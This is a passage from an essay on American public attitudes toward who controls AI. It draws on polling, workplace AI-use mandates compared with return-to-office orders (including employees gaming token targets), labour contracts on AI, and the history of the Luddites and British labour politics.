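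Business leaders worry about control too. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay by a pollster for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, reports that 86% of the business owners and executives surveyed thought full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority. More than half feared that competitors would benefit from models trained on their company's information. An executive who orders employees to use AI may feel just as dependent on the company that supplies it. People at many levels want control, so the wish for it doesn't divide the country neatly into those who make the decisions and everyone else.

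A national poll would have trouble detecting such a division in any case, because the deciders are so few. If a group makes up a fraction w of the population, the share of variation it accounts for is

w(1 − w)(p1 − p2)² / (p(1 − p)),

where p1 is the share of the group giving an answer, p2 is the share of everyone else and p is the overall share. For two equal groups, this is the same as the earlier formula. Now suppose that AI's deciders were 1% of the population and that their views of personal benefit matched the experts', 76% against 24%. The group would account for only about 1.4% of the variation, not 27%. An elite can differ enormously from the public and hardly affect the results of an ordinary poll. Surveys of voters alone therefore can't settle whether the power argument is right, and the best evidence would come from asking executives, investors and officials the same questions.

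### Owners and workers

McClain and colleagues provide one good test of whether economic interest shapes opinion. Among the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Both groups know a great deal about AI, yet they differed by 21 points, while Republicans and Democrats in the public differed by one point on the same question in 2024. Their employers may not be the cause of the experts' disagreement, since people who distrust companies may prefer to work at universities.

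The experts' views also differed by sex, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting AI to have a positive impact on the country. The class version doesn't obviously explain this 27-point gap between people in the same field. The control version might explain it, because 75% of the experts thought AI's designers took men's views into account at least somewhat well, while only 44% thought so of women's views.

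Workers as a whole are less hostile than the class version of the claim implies. The Foundation for American Innovation essay cites an August 2025 survey in which 57% of workers saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat. The figure was 61% among those with a college degree and 55% among those without. In a 2024 poll, about two thirds of small business owners and executives expected AI to help their business. The two polls asked different questions, and only the second was about AI, but the results don't suggest that workers and business leaders are on opposing sides.

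Many people expect what the class version describes. The largest group in the survey by Borwein and colleagues, the Substituters, thought companies would profit at workers' expense, though this group was well short of a majority. Richer people are also more hopeful about AI than poorer people, though many of them live on salaries rather than profits.

Gage notes that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has not united its members behind a class position either. Actors' and writers' unions, for instance, are in a separate fight over consent and payment for the material AI companies use to train their models.

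### Whether distrust makes people populists

The public distrusts both AI companies and the government. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in AI companies and 67% had little or none in government regulation. Because those figures add up to 126%, at least 26% of adults must distrust both. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. Artificial Futures' *Artificial Debates* calls the combination of distrusted companies, gains for the wealthy and a government that people don't expect to act "a textbook setup for a populist backlash".

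However, people with a settled distrust of elites should distrust the government whoever runs it. Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in it swung after Trump replaced Biden, which shows that many Americans' trust depends on who is in power.

Few surveys measure both populist attitudes and views of AI. The political scientist König studied support for using AI in political decisions and found that people with populist views seemed to oppose it. People more committed to liberal democracy were also less supportive. Support was higher only among people who thought that satisfying the public's preferences is enough for a democracy. People who oppose using AI to help make laws may not object to other uses, such as writing advertisements.

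A sense of powerlessness might also make people withdraw from politics. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) describes research in which people who saw AI as replacing human labor were less satisfied with democracy and took less part in political debates about technology. University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that in the same researchers' experiments in the United States and Britain, telling participants that AI replaces jobs significantly lowered their trust in democratic institutions.

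This supports the idea that AI can turn people against institutions before it has taken many jobs. It is bad news for anyone hoping to build a movement on that feeling, since a movement needs people to take part. The researchers suggest reminding people that AI's future is still open. Voting on a data center gives residents a practical reminder of this, which may be one reason local campaigns have done so well.

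### Objections

Many people with little power use AI and like it. About half of American adults use chatbots. In the polling described by the Foundation for American Innovation, 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful than harmful, 39% expected the reverse, and the heaviest users were the most optimistic. A defender of the control version could answer that people like the tools they choose and resent the ones others impose on them. That is plausible, but it needs testing. If it is right, the same people should feel warmer toward AI they can turn off than toward AI they can't. Without such evidence, both liking and disliking AI would count as support for the argument.

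Many of AI's critics have considerable power themselves. Butterick is a lawyer, programmer and author who helps represent plaintiffs suing AI companies. Axios' *The three realities of AI* divides people into enthusiastic "power users", "doubters" who still think of AI as an unreliable chatbot, and "resisters" who understand it and want no part of it. A growing number of technically skilled workers fear that AI will make them obsolete. An essay in the online magazine UnHerd (2026) points out that the professionals under threat include journalists, lawyers and policy staff, whose work shapes how the public sees the political system.

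This objection is weakest against the control version, because skilled professionals have the most discretion to lose. The class version can also withstand it if a well-paid lawyer on a salary counts as a worker. The objection is stronger against the populist version, since populists usually place such people in the elite. A movement that asked truck drivers and lawyers to see themselves together as "ordinary people" would have to overcome decades of resentment between them.

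Powerful people also disagree with each other, as the industry's disputes over regulation and its rival super PACs show. AI Populists can reply that everyone in these disputes already has influence, and Gage calculates that less than 2% of the money came from outside the industry. But the outcome can still matter a great deal to everyone else. If one side wins mandatory testing, the public gets protection it would otherwise lack, and some of the people who made the decision will have been its allies.

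Concern about catastrophe fits the argument less well. If an AI system escaped human control, it could kill its owners along with everyone else, and a publicly owned system could be just as dangerous as a private one. Acemoglu and Johnson think talk of killer robots draws attention away from automation and inequality, and Butterick thinks extinction is much less likely than a gradual loss of democracy. Those are judgments about probability, and they don't show that the danger depends on who owns the system. Power does affect who gets to take the risk, because a few companies can decide to build a system that endangers people who never agreed to it. Solving that problem of control would still leave the technical problem of making the system safe.

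The last objection is that organizers, not the people themselves, have decided that "the powerless" are a group. A resident angry about an electricity bill may only want a lower bill. The AI Populists openly hope to lead such people from complaints about immediate harms to demands for structural change, but people don't always follow. Voters in the 2024 poll that Vorland cited favored protecting data far more than breaking up Meta.

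Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* shows the same problem from a sympathetic point of view. Its writer suspects that much of the hostility to AI comes from seeing a handful of extremely rich people make all the big decisions. But he concedes that what seems logical to him has "at best a highly uncertain relationship to popular sentiment". People can come to identify with a label that organizers use for them, as millions did with "working class". Polls showing that people distrust AI companies don't show whether that has happened here. That would require evidence that people who dislike AI for different reasons see one another as on the same side.

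### When one party adopts the argument

The power argument depends on people in both parties sharing a complaint, so it would be much weaker if one party adopted that complaint as its own. Suppose that 60% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats agree that too few people decide how to use AI. Democratic leaders then turn the idea into a campaign slogan about Trump and his "tech oligarchs". Agreement rises to 75% among Democrats and falls to 45% among Republicans, who see the slogan as an attack on their president. If the parties are the same size, overall agreement is still 60%, but the party gap has gone from zero to −30 points and party now explains about 9% of the variation in answers. A smaller version of this happened to confidence in AI companies between 2024 and 2026.

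Organizers could lose supporters by politicizing AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, conclude that politicizing the issue reduces its potential to mobilize people. Politicians may do it anyway, because a dispute can help a candidate even if it weakens a broad movement.

The argument could also spread in both parties while each blames different people. The UnHerd essay predicts a contest between "Humanists" and "Tech Accelerationists" that cuts across left and right. It cites the similar positions taken by Sanders and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. In December 2025, DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" that would protect personal data and let local governments block data centers. Sanders wants a national halt to construction so that AI works "for workers, not just billionaires". Both proposals would limit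 the companies, but a Republican can blame Silicon Valley liberals while a Democrat blames Trump's donors. A poll on whether too few people control AI would then show almost no party gap, despite this disagreement over who is to blame.

The UnHerd essay also predicts that voters will blame Republicans, who were in office when it was published, for job losses over the next few years. That would turn a complaint about power into an ordinary vote against the party in charge. But the blame could shift to Democrats. From January 2027, they will control Congress and govern more of the states where companies want to build data centers, so they will have to make some of the decisions that people resent.

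## Orders to use AI at work and the return-to-office dispute

Employers can order their staff to use AI, and many have done so since 2025, a few years after they told staff who had worked from home during the pandemic to come back to the office. The return-to-office dispute is a useful precedent because it has had longer to divide people by party and because a president has taken a side in it.

### Dash's comparison

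In *"AI-first" is the new Return To Office*, the technology entrepreneur and blogger Anil Dash (2025) wrote about chief executives declaring that all work at their companies must be "AI-first". He found it odd that they had to insist. He had been at workplaces when they adopted spreadsheets, email and the web, and nobody there had to prove in a performance review that they were using them. He argues that capable people will pick up AI tools if the tools are good, and that a manager who thinks staff can't recognize a good tool is a bad leader.

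Dash thinks these memos are really aimed at other executives and investors, and that imposing AI on workers shows them the company is following the trend in the "right" way. He thinks return-to-office orders sent the same signal and were often a reaction to the power workers had shown in the racial justice activism of 2020. He doesn't reject AI itself. He codes with it at weekends, concedes that some people adopt it without being told to, and suggests that companies vet a set of tools and let employees choose.

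His evidence about motives is thin, consisting mostly of executives using almost identical phrases. He also claims that AI helps people who are bad at a task but is probably the wrong tool for people who are great at it. That looks less plausible now. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that some of Microsoft's most senior engineers were among the company's five heaviest users of AI.

### How an AI mandate works

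Dash traces the trend to Tobias Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops. Lütke sent his staff a memo in late March 2025 and posted it publicly when it began to leak. Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO* lists the memo's six points. Everyone had to use AI, including executives, and every project had to use it at the prototype stage. Employees had to share what they learned, and AI use would count in performance and peer reviews. Before hiring, teams had to show "why they cannot get what they want done using AI" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

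Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, followed in April. His memo, which Willison (2025) reproduces, made AI use part of hiring and performance reviews. Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work AI could handle, and a team could add staff only if it couldn't automate more of its work.

Some longtime Duolingo users said they were deleting the app, and employees asked whether the company wanted AI for its own sake. In *‘I’m not going to force you’*, Munis (2026) reports that von Ahn dropped AI use from performance reviews after about a year. He said the company had been pushing something that in some cases "did not fit".

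Other employers tightened their rules in 2026. Meta made AI adoption a formal part of performance reviews and tracked it on dashboards, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*. The software company Omnisend offered outstanding AI users raises of 2% to 4%. Royle's *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI course* (2026) reports that employees at Remote, which manages payroll and hiring for other companies, would miss expectations in their review if they skipped the course. *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes an internet company in Shenzhen that required programmers to generate more than 80% of their code with AI. Programmers there complained that the tracking system had counted their AI code as handwritten.

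Many employers count tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Munis (2026) reports that one Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token use and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) puts total use at more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Amazon employees reportedly ran an AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. Amazon had told them that the ranking wouldn't affect their reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it.

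These stories don't show how common such gaming is, but *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured it at a large Chinese medical-device company. The company gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025, and only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required 200 queries a month and threatened repeat offenders with a fine of about 2% of monthly pay. Another 31.2% of employees first used the assistant in April and 9.1% in May, so about 45% had never used it two months into the mandate.

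Employees who did use it rarely went far past the target. Of these users, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries surged near the end of each month, and 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

In July headquarters cut the target to 100, but some branches switched later than others and some never did. The researchers could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per person per month, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

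That last figure is surprisingly large. Even if each missing query had taken five minutes, 29 of them would have taken less than two and a half hours, or about 1.5% of a working month. Branches also weren't chosen at random, although sales had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch. The evidence of gaming is much stronger than the evidence about sales, because the researchers could read every query.

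The results count partly against Dash. The assistant could cut a salesperson's preparation for a hospital visit from 40–60 minutes to about 10, but few employees tried it until the company required them to. However, such a requirement can also lead employees to fake using a tool.

### Executives and employees

Company leaders tend to think more highly of their AI programs than their staff do. Huxiu cites a 2025 survey of 1,600 managers and employees in which 75% of leaders and 45% of employees thought their company's use of AI over the past year had been successful. The figures match those in a survey from Writer, which sells AI software to businesses. The leaders, however, were judging their own decisions. If the two groups are equal in size, rank accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers, by the formula used earlier for party. That is more than party accounted for in any of the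 polls on AI or data centers, except when people had to choose a party.

WalkMe also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells software that helps employees use other software. In its global survey, more than a third of employees had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take longer. Gallup found in 2026 that only 17% of weekly AI users at companies that had adopted it gave its effect on their productivity the highest possible rating, though many of the others may have seen smaller gains.

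Employees are clearer about wanting a say in new technology. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* reports on a survey of more than 18,000 working Americans, run with Jobs for the Future, the Families & Workers Fund and the Upjohn Institute, in which 55% said they had less influence over new technology at work than they should. The figure was 61% among employees whose employers monitored them "a lot" with technology and 45% among those who were not monitored. A larger share, 69%, wanted more influence over their pay.

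### What office orders did

In *Return-to-Office Mandates* (2023), Yuye Ding and Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh studied which large companies ordered staff back to the office and what followed. Their sample from the S&P 500, an index of the largest US-listed companies, included 137 firms that had issued such orders. Firms were more likely to issue them after their shares had performed poorly and when their chief executives tended to be controlling. Ding and Ma conclude that managers used the orders to reassert control and to blame employees for bad results. But managers at a struggling company might sincerely believe that remote work was part of the problem.

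The researchers compared changes at these firms with changes over the same period at firms without an order. Employees gave lower ratings for overall satisfaction, work-life balance and senior management on Glassdoor, a site where people review their employers. Financial performance and market value did not change significantly. Unhappy employees may be especially likely to post reviews, and the researchers could have missed a small financial gain or loss.

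A later study suggests that return-to-office orders also led employees to leave. *Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2025) followed more than three million online profiles of workers at 54 technology and financial firms. Abnormal turnover rose by 13–14% after an order, and the increase was nearly three times as large for women as for men. The average time to fill a vacancy grew from 51 to 63 days.

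Flynn, Ghent and Nair (2024), in *Determinants and Consequences of Return to Office Policies*, covered a much wider range of companies and found that only about a tenth of the announced policies required most employees to come in five days a week. Larger firms, and firms with older or male chief executives, were more likely to impose strict rules. Share prices didn't move noticeably in response, which could mean that investors thought firms had chosen well, or that nobody knew which policy was best.

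The best evidence on the effects of hybrid work comes from a randomized trial at the Chinese travel company Trip.com, reported in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024). The trial split 1,612 graduate employees into two groups by birthday. For six months from August 2021, those born on odd-numbered days could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came into the office all five days. The table shows the share who quit.

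| Group | Five days in the office | Option of two days at home |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| Non-managers | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| Managers | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Women | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| Men | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Commute longer than 90 minutes a day | 6.0% | 2.9% |

The groups did not differ in performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, or in the amount of code their engineers wrote. Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to change productivity by −2.6% on average, while non-managers expected +0.7%. Afterward, the averages were +1.0% and +1.6%, too close to tell apart. Experience with hybrid work therefore settled much of the disagreement between managers and staff.

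The trial did not test fully remote work, and it took place at one company, whose co-founder James Liang co-wrote the paper. It is still much better evidence than either side usually offers.

### Whether return to office sorted by party

Before 2025, neither party was clearly identified with return-to-office policies. In 2023 Joe Biden's White House pressed federal agencies to bring more staff back, and the Democratic mayors of Washington and New York wanted office workers back to revive their downtowns. Republicans were more united about government employees in particular. In February 2023 House Republicans passed a bill to return federal telework to its pre-pandemic level, with almost no Democratic support.

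After Trump won the 2024 election, Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy's cost-cutting project, DOGE, proposed eliminating remote work for federal employees (Rogelberg, 2024, *Return-to-office mandates are associated with an exodus of high performers, research finds*). The two men had written that they would welcome the resulting resignations. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump told agencies to end remote work arrangements and bring employees back full time, with exemptions where agency heads thought them necessary.

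President Trump's stand on office work was not enough to make the issue partisan. Many Democrats in Washington objected, but within about two months two prominent Democratic governors acted more like other employers than like opponents of Trump and issued office orders of their own. Gavin Newsom told many of California's state employees to come in four days a week, and Tim Walz, the party's candidate for vice president in 2024, told many of Minnesota's to come in for at least half of their working days. Unions opposed both orders, and Newsom later postponed his.

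Few polls break down opinion on return-to-office orders by party, so it is harder to say how voters' views changed. A wide party gap on the federal order would also be difficult to interpret. Many Republicans distrust the federal bureaucracy, and a Republican who works from home for an insurance company could approve of the order and still resent a similar one from her own boss. A better test would be to ask the same people about private employers' orders before and after January 2025. Without that evidence, the federal order shows that a president can make one version of a workplace dispute partisan, but not that the rest of the dispute becomes partisan too.

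### Where the comparison holds

In both disputes, executives give an order and measure compliance by something easy to count. *How unpopular are return-to-office mandates?* (Confino, 2024) reports that Meta tracked office attendance through badge swipes and warned that repeated absence could lead to lower ratings or dismissal. Two years later Meta was tracking AI use. A popular complaint at Google was "Check my work, not my badge", and von Ahn conceded much the same point about AI when he went back to judging employees on how well they did their jobs.

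Badge swipes and token counts don't show whether someone has done good work. Stephan Meier of Columbia Business School told Confino that managers without the right performance measures fall back on whether they can see someone's face. An engineer at Microsoft told The Pragmatic Engineer that they were inflating their token use to avoid being seen as using too little AI, not to top the leaderboard. Such compliance mainly shows that an employee is going along with the plan.

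Executives who order staff to use AI don't always order them back to the office. Shopify has let most of its staff work from home since 2020, and Remote has no central office. A general wish to control employees therefore doesn't explain the two companies' AI rules very well, although a wish to impress investors might.

### Where it breaks down

Orders to use AI differ from orders to return to the office because AI might be able to do the employee's job. Shopify and Duolingo made this explicit when they required teams to consider automation before hiring. Employees who use AI well may therefore help to show that the company needs fewer of them. One worker in Huxiu's article leaves the AI's mistakes uncorrected for fear of being fired once it has learned the job. Such fears give people a reason to hide what AI can do, which makes it harder for a company to find out whether its order is working.

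Some employees also want AI before anyone orders them to use it. Programmers at small Chinese companies told reporters that they were paying for it out of their own wages, and heavy use can cost 500 to 1,000 yuan a month. Many people like working in an office too, but they rarely pay their employer to do so. Some of the programmers may feel that they can't keep up without AI, but that is different from obeying a boss.

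AI is also improving quickly, whereas the benefits of commuting to an office are much the same in 2026 as they were in 2023. A trial like the one at Trip.com therefore stays informative for years, but AI may now easily do a task it handled badly last spring. An employee who gave up on AI after a bad experience could be wrong to keep avoiding it, and a manager has a legitimate reason to ask people to try again, though that is a better argument for regular experiments than for a monthly quota.

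Employers also pay each time their staff use AI, whereas a company that already rents an office pays little extra when more people come in. By July 2026, rising costs had led some employers to rethink simply telling staff to use more AI, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). Employers may drop token targets to save money, even if employees' objections never persuade them.

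### Contracts that gave workers a say

Some workers have won formal limits on AI. Hollywood's film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and their new contract gave them much of the choice that Dash recommends. A writer may use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio can't require it. Studios must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and they can't use such material to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The two sides left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts.

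Other unions bargained over jobs. Later in 2023, casino and hotel workers in Las Vegas won advance notice of new technology and $2,000 in severance for each year of service if technology eliminated their job. In 2025, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract that barred fully automated port equipment. Trump promotes AI, but he had publicly sided with the dockworkers against automation. He broke with his party's usual sympathy for management, perhaps because many dockworkers are the kind of voters he wants.

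These contracts are enforceable. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the news organization Politico had broken its agreement with its journalists by introducing AI tools without proper notice or human oversight. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Most employees ordered to use AI have no union contract to invoke, and quietly gaming the count of their AI use is often the safest way to object.

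## The Luddites and what their case shows

English textile workers in the early nineteenth century had fewer ways to object to a machine than an office worker without a union contract has now. Most of them couldn't vote, and Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* notes that a law of 1799 banned unions and collective bargaining. From 1811 some of them broke machines instead, in the name of an invented leader called Ned Ludd. "Luddite" later came to mean someone who blindly hates technology, but some critics of AI now use it with pride because they see the Luddites as people who fought over power, not machines. The case also shows that such a fight can take a long time to reach party politics, since workers' grievances about industry took most of a century to divide the British parties.

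### Three trades in three regions

Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, describes three regional disputes that shared a name.

| Region | Main trade | What the Luddites attacked |
|---|---|---|
| East Midlands, around Nottingham | Framework knitters, who made stockings and lace | Wide knitting frames used for cheap stockings, and frames working below the agreed rates |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | Croppers, who gave woolen cloth a smooth finish | Shearing frames, which did the croppers' work |
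| Lancashire and Cheshire | Cotton weavers | Power looms in factories |

Knitters had long used the wide frame for other goods without complaint. They objected when hosiers, the merchants who handed out the work, used it to make flat cloth that was then cut out and sewn up the back to make stockings. Knitters thought these "cut-ups" would ruin the trade's reputation, and apprentices could make them with little training. Hosiers were also cutting piece rates, and some paid in goods instead of money. Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' writings, also notes a complaint about "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

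Early in 1811 knitters disabled wide frames by removing a set of wires, which did no lasting damage. On March 11, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd in the village of Arnold broke about fifty frames. Two weeks later Nottingham's hosiers recommended a return to the old prices. That held through the summer, but trade worsened, hosiers used more wide frames, and the attacks resumed in November. The attackers could be selective even when angry. After one of them was shot dead at a hosier's house, they forced their way in and smashed the furniture and every wide frame, but left the standard frames alone.

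The croppers had more reason to fear the machine itself. They trimmed cloth with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds, and the shearing frame did the same work with much less skill. By early April 1812 most small workshops in the West Riding had taken down their frames or had them smashed by Luddites. The large mills were harder to attack. At Rawfolds the owner, William Cartwright, and a party of soldiers fired on the attackers from behind flagstones and fatally wounded two men. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall.

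In Lancashire and Cheshire, attacks on factories overlapped with food riots and radical politics. A crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms. After an attack on another mill, at Middleton, troops fought the rioters, and the dead were two cotton workers, two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. The rioters evidently included people whose work a loom could not do.

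Hunger and the war with France contributed to Luddism. Two poor harvests had raised food prices, and Britain's trade restrictions against Napoleon had led the United States to close its ports to British ships. Binfield points out that Luddism faded because the government used soldiers and spies, but also because it withdrew those restrictions, food became cheaper and some employers made concessions. That cheaper food helped suggests machines were not the Luddites' only grievance.

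### Petitions, soldiers and the gallows

Workers in all three regions had tried lawful methods. The knitters relied on a royal charter from Charles II, which they believed allowed only stockings made in one piece. Croppers had fought to keep the laws regulating the woolen trade, but Parliament repealed them in 1809. Cotton weavers had organized petitions and a strike in 1808. In the spring of 1812 the knitters gathered more than 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to regulate their trade. The House of Lords rejected the bill in July. Gravener Henson, the knitters' leader, blamed "Dr Smith's Disciples", meaning followers of the free-market economist Adam Smith.

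Parliament moved much faster to punish frame-breaking. The government introduced a bill on February 14, 1812, to make it a capital crime, and the bill became law five weeks later. *Frame Work Bill*, in Hansard, the official record of debates, gives the main Commons vote as 94 to 17. The existing penalty was up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and opponents objected that nobody had yet tried to enforce it. They also expected witnesses to keep quiet if their evidence could hang a neighbor. Nottingham's town clerk, who opposed the Luddites, had heard the same from his own informers.

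The government also sent troops. Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952) puts their number at 12,000, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to fight the French in Spain and Portugal in 1808. Randall's regional figures add up to about 13,000, and he cites an estimate of perhaps 35,000 including local militia.

The first trials, at Nottingham in March 1812, dealt with offenses committed before the new law, so the judges could only transport the guilty. Randall counts five men sentenced to transportation, while Luddite Bicentenary (2012), a history blog, counts seven. Special courts then sat in the north, and the authorities hanged two people at Chester and eight at Lancaster. Lancaster Castle's *The Lancashire Riots* records four death sentences for the fire at Westhoughton alone. *Proceedings at York Special Commission, January 1813* covers the trials of 64 people. According to Executed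 Today's *1813*, the authorities there hanged three people for killing a manufacturer and another fourteen on January 16.

That makes 27 executions in less than a year. The new law covered only knitting and lace machinery, so the northern death sentences must have rested on other laws, such as those against murder, arson and burglary. Frame-breaking returned to the Midlands in 1814 and again in 1816, when Luddites wrecked more than fifty machines at a lace factory in Loughborough.

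### Bargaining, class or control

Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, called much machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered across dozens of villages, with no strike fund, could not easily stop work together, and a hosier could always find someone hungry enough to take the job. Breaking the frames stopped production even when replacements were willing to work. Miners in Northumberland had already won a sizeable raise this way in the 1740s, by burning pit-head machinery. Hobsbawm also describes wreckers in Lancashire around 1780 who spared spinning machines small enough for a cottage and broke the larger ones, which only a factory could use.

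Hobsbawm's account explains Nottingham better than Yorkshire. A Nottingham knitter could live with a wide frame if it made the right goods at the right price, but no piece rate would have saved the Yorkshire croppers' jobs from the shearing frame. Hobsbawm accepts that some machine-breaking was hostile to the machine itself, but he thinks there was surprisingly little of it, partly because employers tended to install machines in good times, when displaced workers could find other work.

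For generations, the law had at least claimed to protect customary prices, apprenticeships and standards of work. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) presents the Luddites as important because their rulers were abandoning this role. In a passage Randall quotes, Thompson argued that Parliament was imposing free markets "against the will and conscience of" working people. In his account, resisting this together helped them to see themselves as a class. Thompson also thought the movement came close to revolution, while Malcolm Thomis saw almost no link to radical politics. Later research by J. R. Dinwiddy took a middle position, finding that trade disputes and political plots mixed in the north but not in the Midlands.

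Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, reads their story as a struggle over who controls technology. In the podcast interview *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he argues that the machines of 1811 were often crude, and that they mattered because owners used them to cut wages and get around the rules of a trade. He would judge AI the same way, by whether workers have a democratic say in how employers introduce it.

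Merchant is persuasive about the wide frame, which was a cheap way to make worse stockings, but he makes life before the factory sound better than it was. He says cloth workers set their own hours and had nice lives, but Randall describes knitters who mostly rented their frames, owed the rent even when there was no work and struggled to keep any independence. The Nottingham men were not resisting factories, since hosiery was still a village industry.

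Control could also mean keeping other workers out. The knitters complained about the growing number of women in the trade, and in some raids they smashed frames because women worked them. Some employers opposed machines too. A large employer's machines could ruin a small employer almost as easily as they could ruin a weaver. Hobsbawm notes that merchants and manufacturers in Rossendale, in Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms years before workers smashed any.

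### Whether workers gained in the end

Many economic historians would reply to all three writers that mechanization made workers far richer than custom could have. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson (1983), in *English Workers' Living Standards During the Industrial Revolution*, estimated that manual workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Much cheaper cloth helped anyone who bought clothes. Britain's population roughly doubled in the first half of the century, and growth on that scale had previously tended to push wages down. On this view, the fair comparison is with how that larger population would have fared without the machines.

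Charles Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, used different figures for prices and earnings and found a much smaller gain, of less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Robert Allen (2009) compared wages with output in *Engels' Pause*. He found that from 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

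Multiplying the two periods together gives

output per worker: 1.46 × 1.90 ≈ 2.8

real wages: 1.12 × 2.23 ≈ 2.5.

By 1900 the average worker earned about two and a half times as much as in 1780, but almost all the gain came after 1840. A cropper who was 25 in 1812 would have been 53 by the time wages began to catch up. The worst-hit trades also fared much worse than the average. A Lancashire handloom weaver could expect about six shillings a day in 1792 and less than six shillings a week in 1826.

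Allen's figures undermine the assurance that workers had only to wait a little, but they don't prove that machines held wages down. War, bad harvests and population growth all contributed, and Allen stresses that industry needed a great deal of investment, which came out of rising profits. The figures also don't support the simplest version of Merchant's case. Merchant gives much of the credit for later improvement to unions and labor laws, but wages were rising quickly before unions had secure legal status and before most workers had the vote.

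### From Byron to the Labour Party

The Tories, who governed in 1812, were broadly the party of crown, church and land. The Whigs opposed them and were friendlier to political reform. Lord Byron, the poet, gave his first speech in the House of Lords against the frame-breaking bill on February 27. He described men "meagre with famine, sullen with despair" and asked whether the government meant to put a gibbet in every field. A few days later he attacked the bill's supporters in an anonymous poem, *Ode to the Framers of the Frame Bill*. The leading Whig lords sided with him but lost a vote to delay the bill, 32 to 17.

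The speeches show that the parties were divided over the bill more than over the technology. In Hansard's report of the debate, Lord Eldon, the Tory lord chancellor, told the House that improved machinery was to the workers' advantage. The Earl of Lauderdale, who opposed the bill, agreed, saying that nothing could be more certain. Byron mocked this idea but conceded that the new frames might have done no harm in better times. The Whigs objected to the hanging, the haste and the government's trade policy. Nobody in the debate proposed the regulated trade that the knitters wanted.

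Some Luddites did follow party politics. One threatening letter from Yorkshire gave the "immediate Cause" of the attacks as a letter from the Prince Regent, who was ruling for his sick father. The Regent's letter had disappointed the Whig leaders Grey and Grenville because he was keeping the Tory ministers in office. But this is only one threatening letter, and its author may have been more radical than the croppers he claimed to speak for. A Whig government might have hanged fewer people, but it probably would not have banned the shearing frame.

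By the 1830s, the argument had moved from machines to the hours people spent working at them, and the parties were divided in a different way. Richard Oastler, a Tory land agent in Yorkshire, published a letter in 1830 that compared child labor in Bradford's mills to slavery. The next year he agreed to work with radical workingmen from Huddersfield, although he was a church-and-king conservative who disliked their democratic ideas. Their allies in Parliament included Lord Ashley, a Tory aristocrat, and John Fielden, a radical who owned cotton mills himself. Their opponents included Robert Peel, a Tory prime minister, and liberal manufacturers such as John Bright, who thought the state had no business setting adults' hours. The campaign won in 1847, when Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day.

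Factory reform therefore cut across party lines. The alliance behind it resembles the one between Sanders and Bannon, except that Oastler and the radicals wanted the same law. In 1812, by contrast, the parties hardly argued over the machines the Luddites opposed. Leaders on both sides favored the machines, and few of the people who objected to them could vote.

Labor became a party question only after workers could vote and organize. Parliament lifted the ban on unions in 1824 and extended the vote to many workingmen in 1867 and 1884. Both parties then competed for their support. A Liberal government gave unions legal recognition in 1871, and a Conservative one legalized peaceful picketing in 1875. In 1900 unions and socialist groups set up a committee to elect their own members of Parliament. The next year a court ruling made unions liable for losses caused by strikes, which led many more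 unions to join. The committee became the Labour Party in 1906, and by 1922 Labour had overtaken the Liberals as the main rival to the Conservatives.

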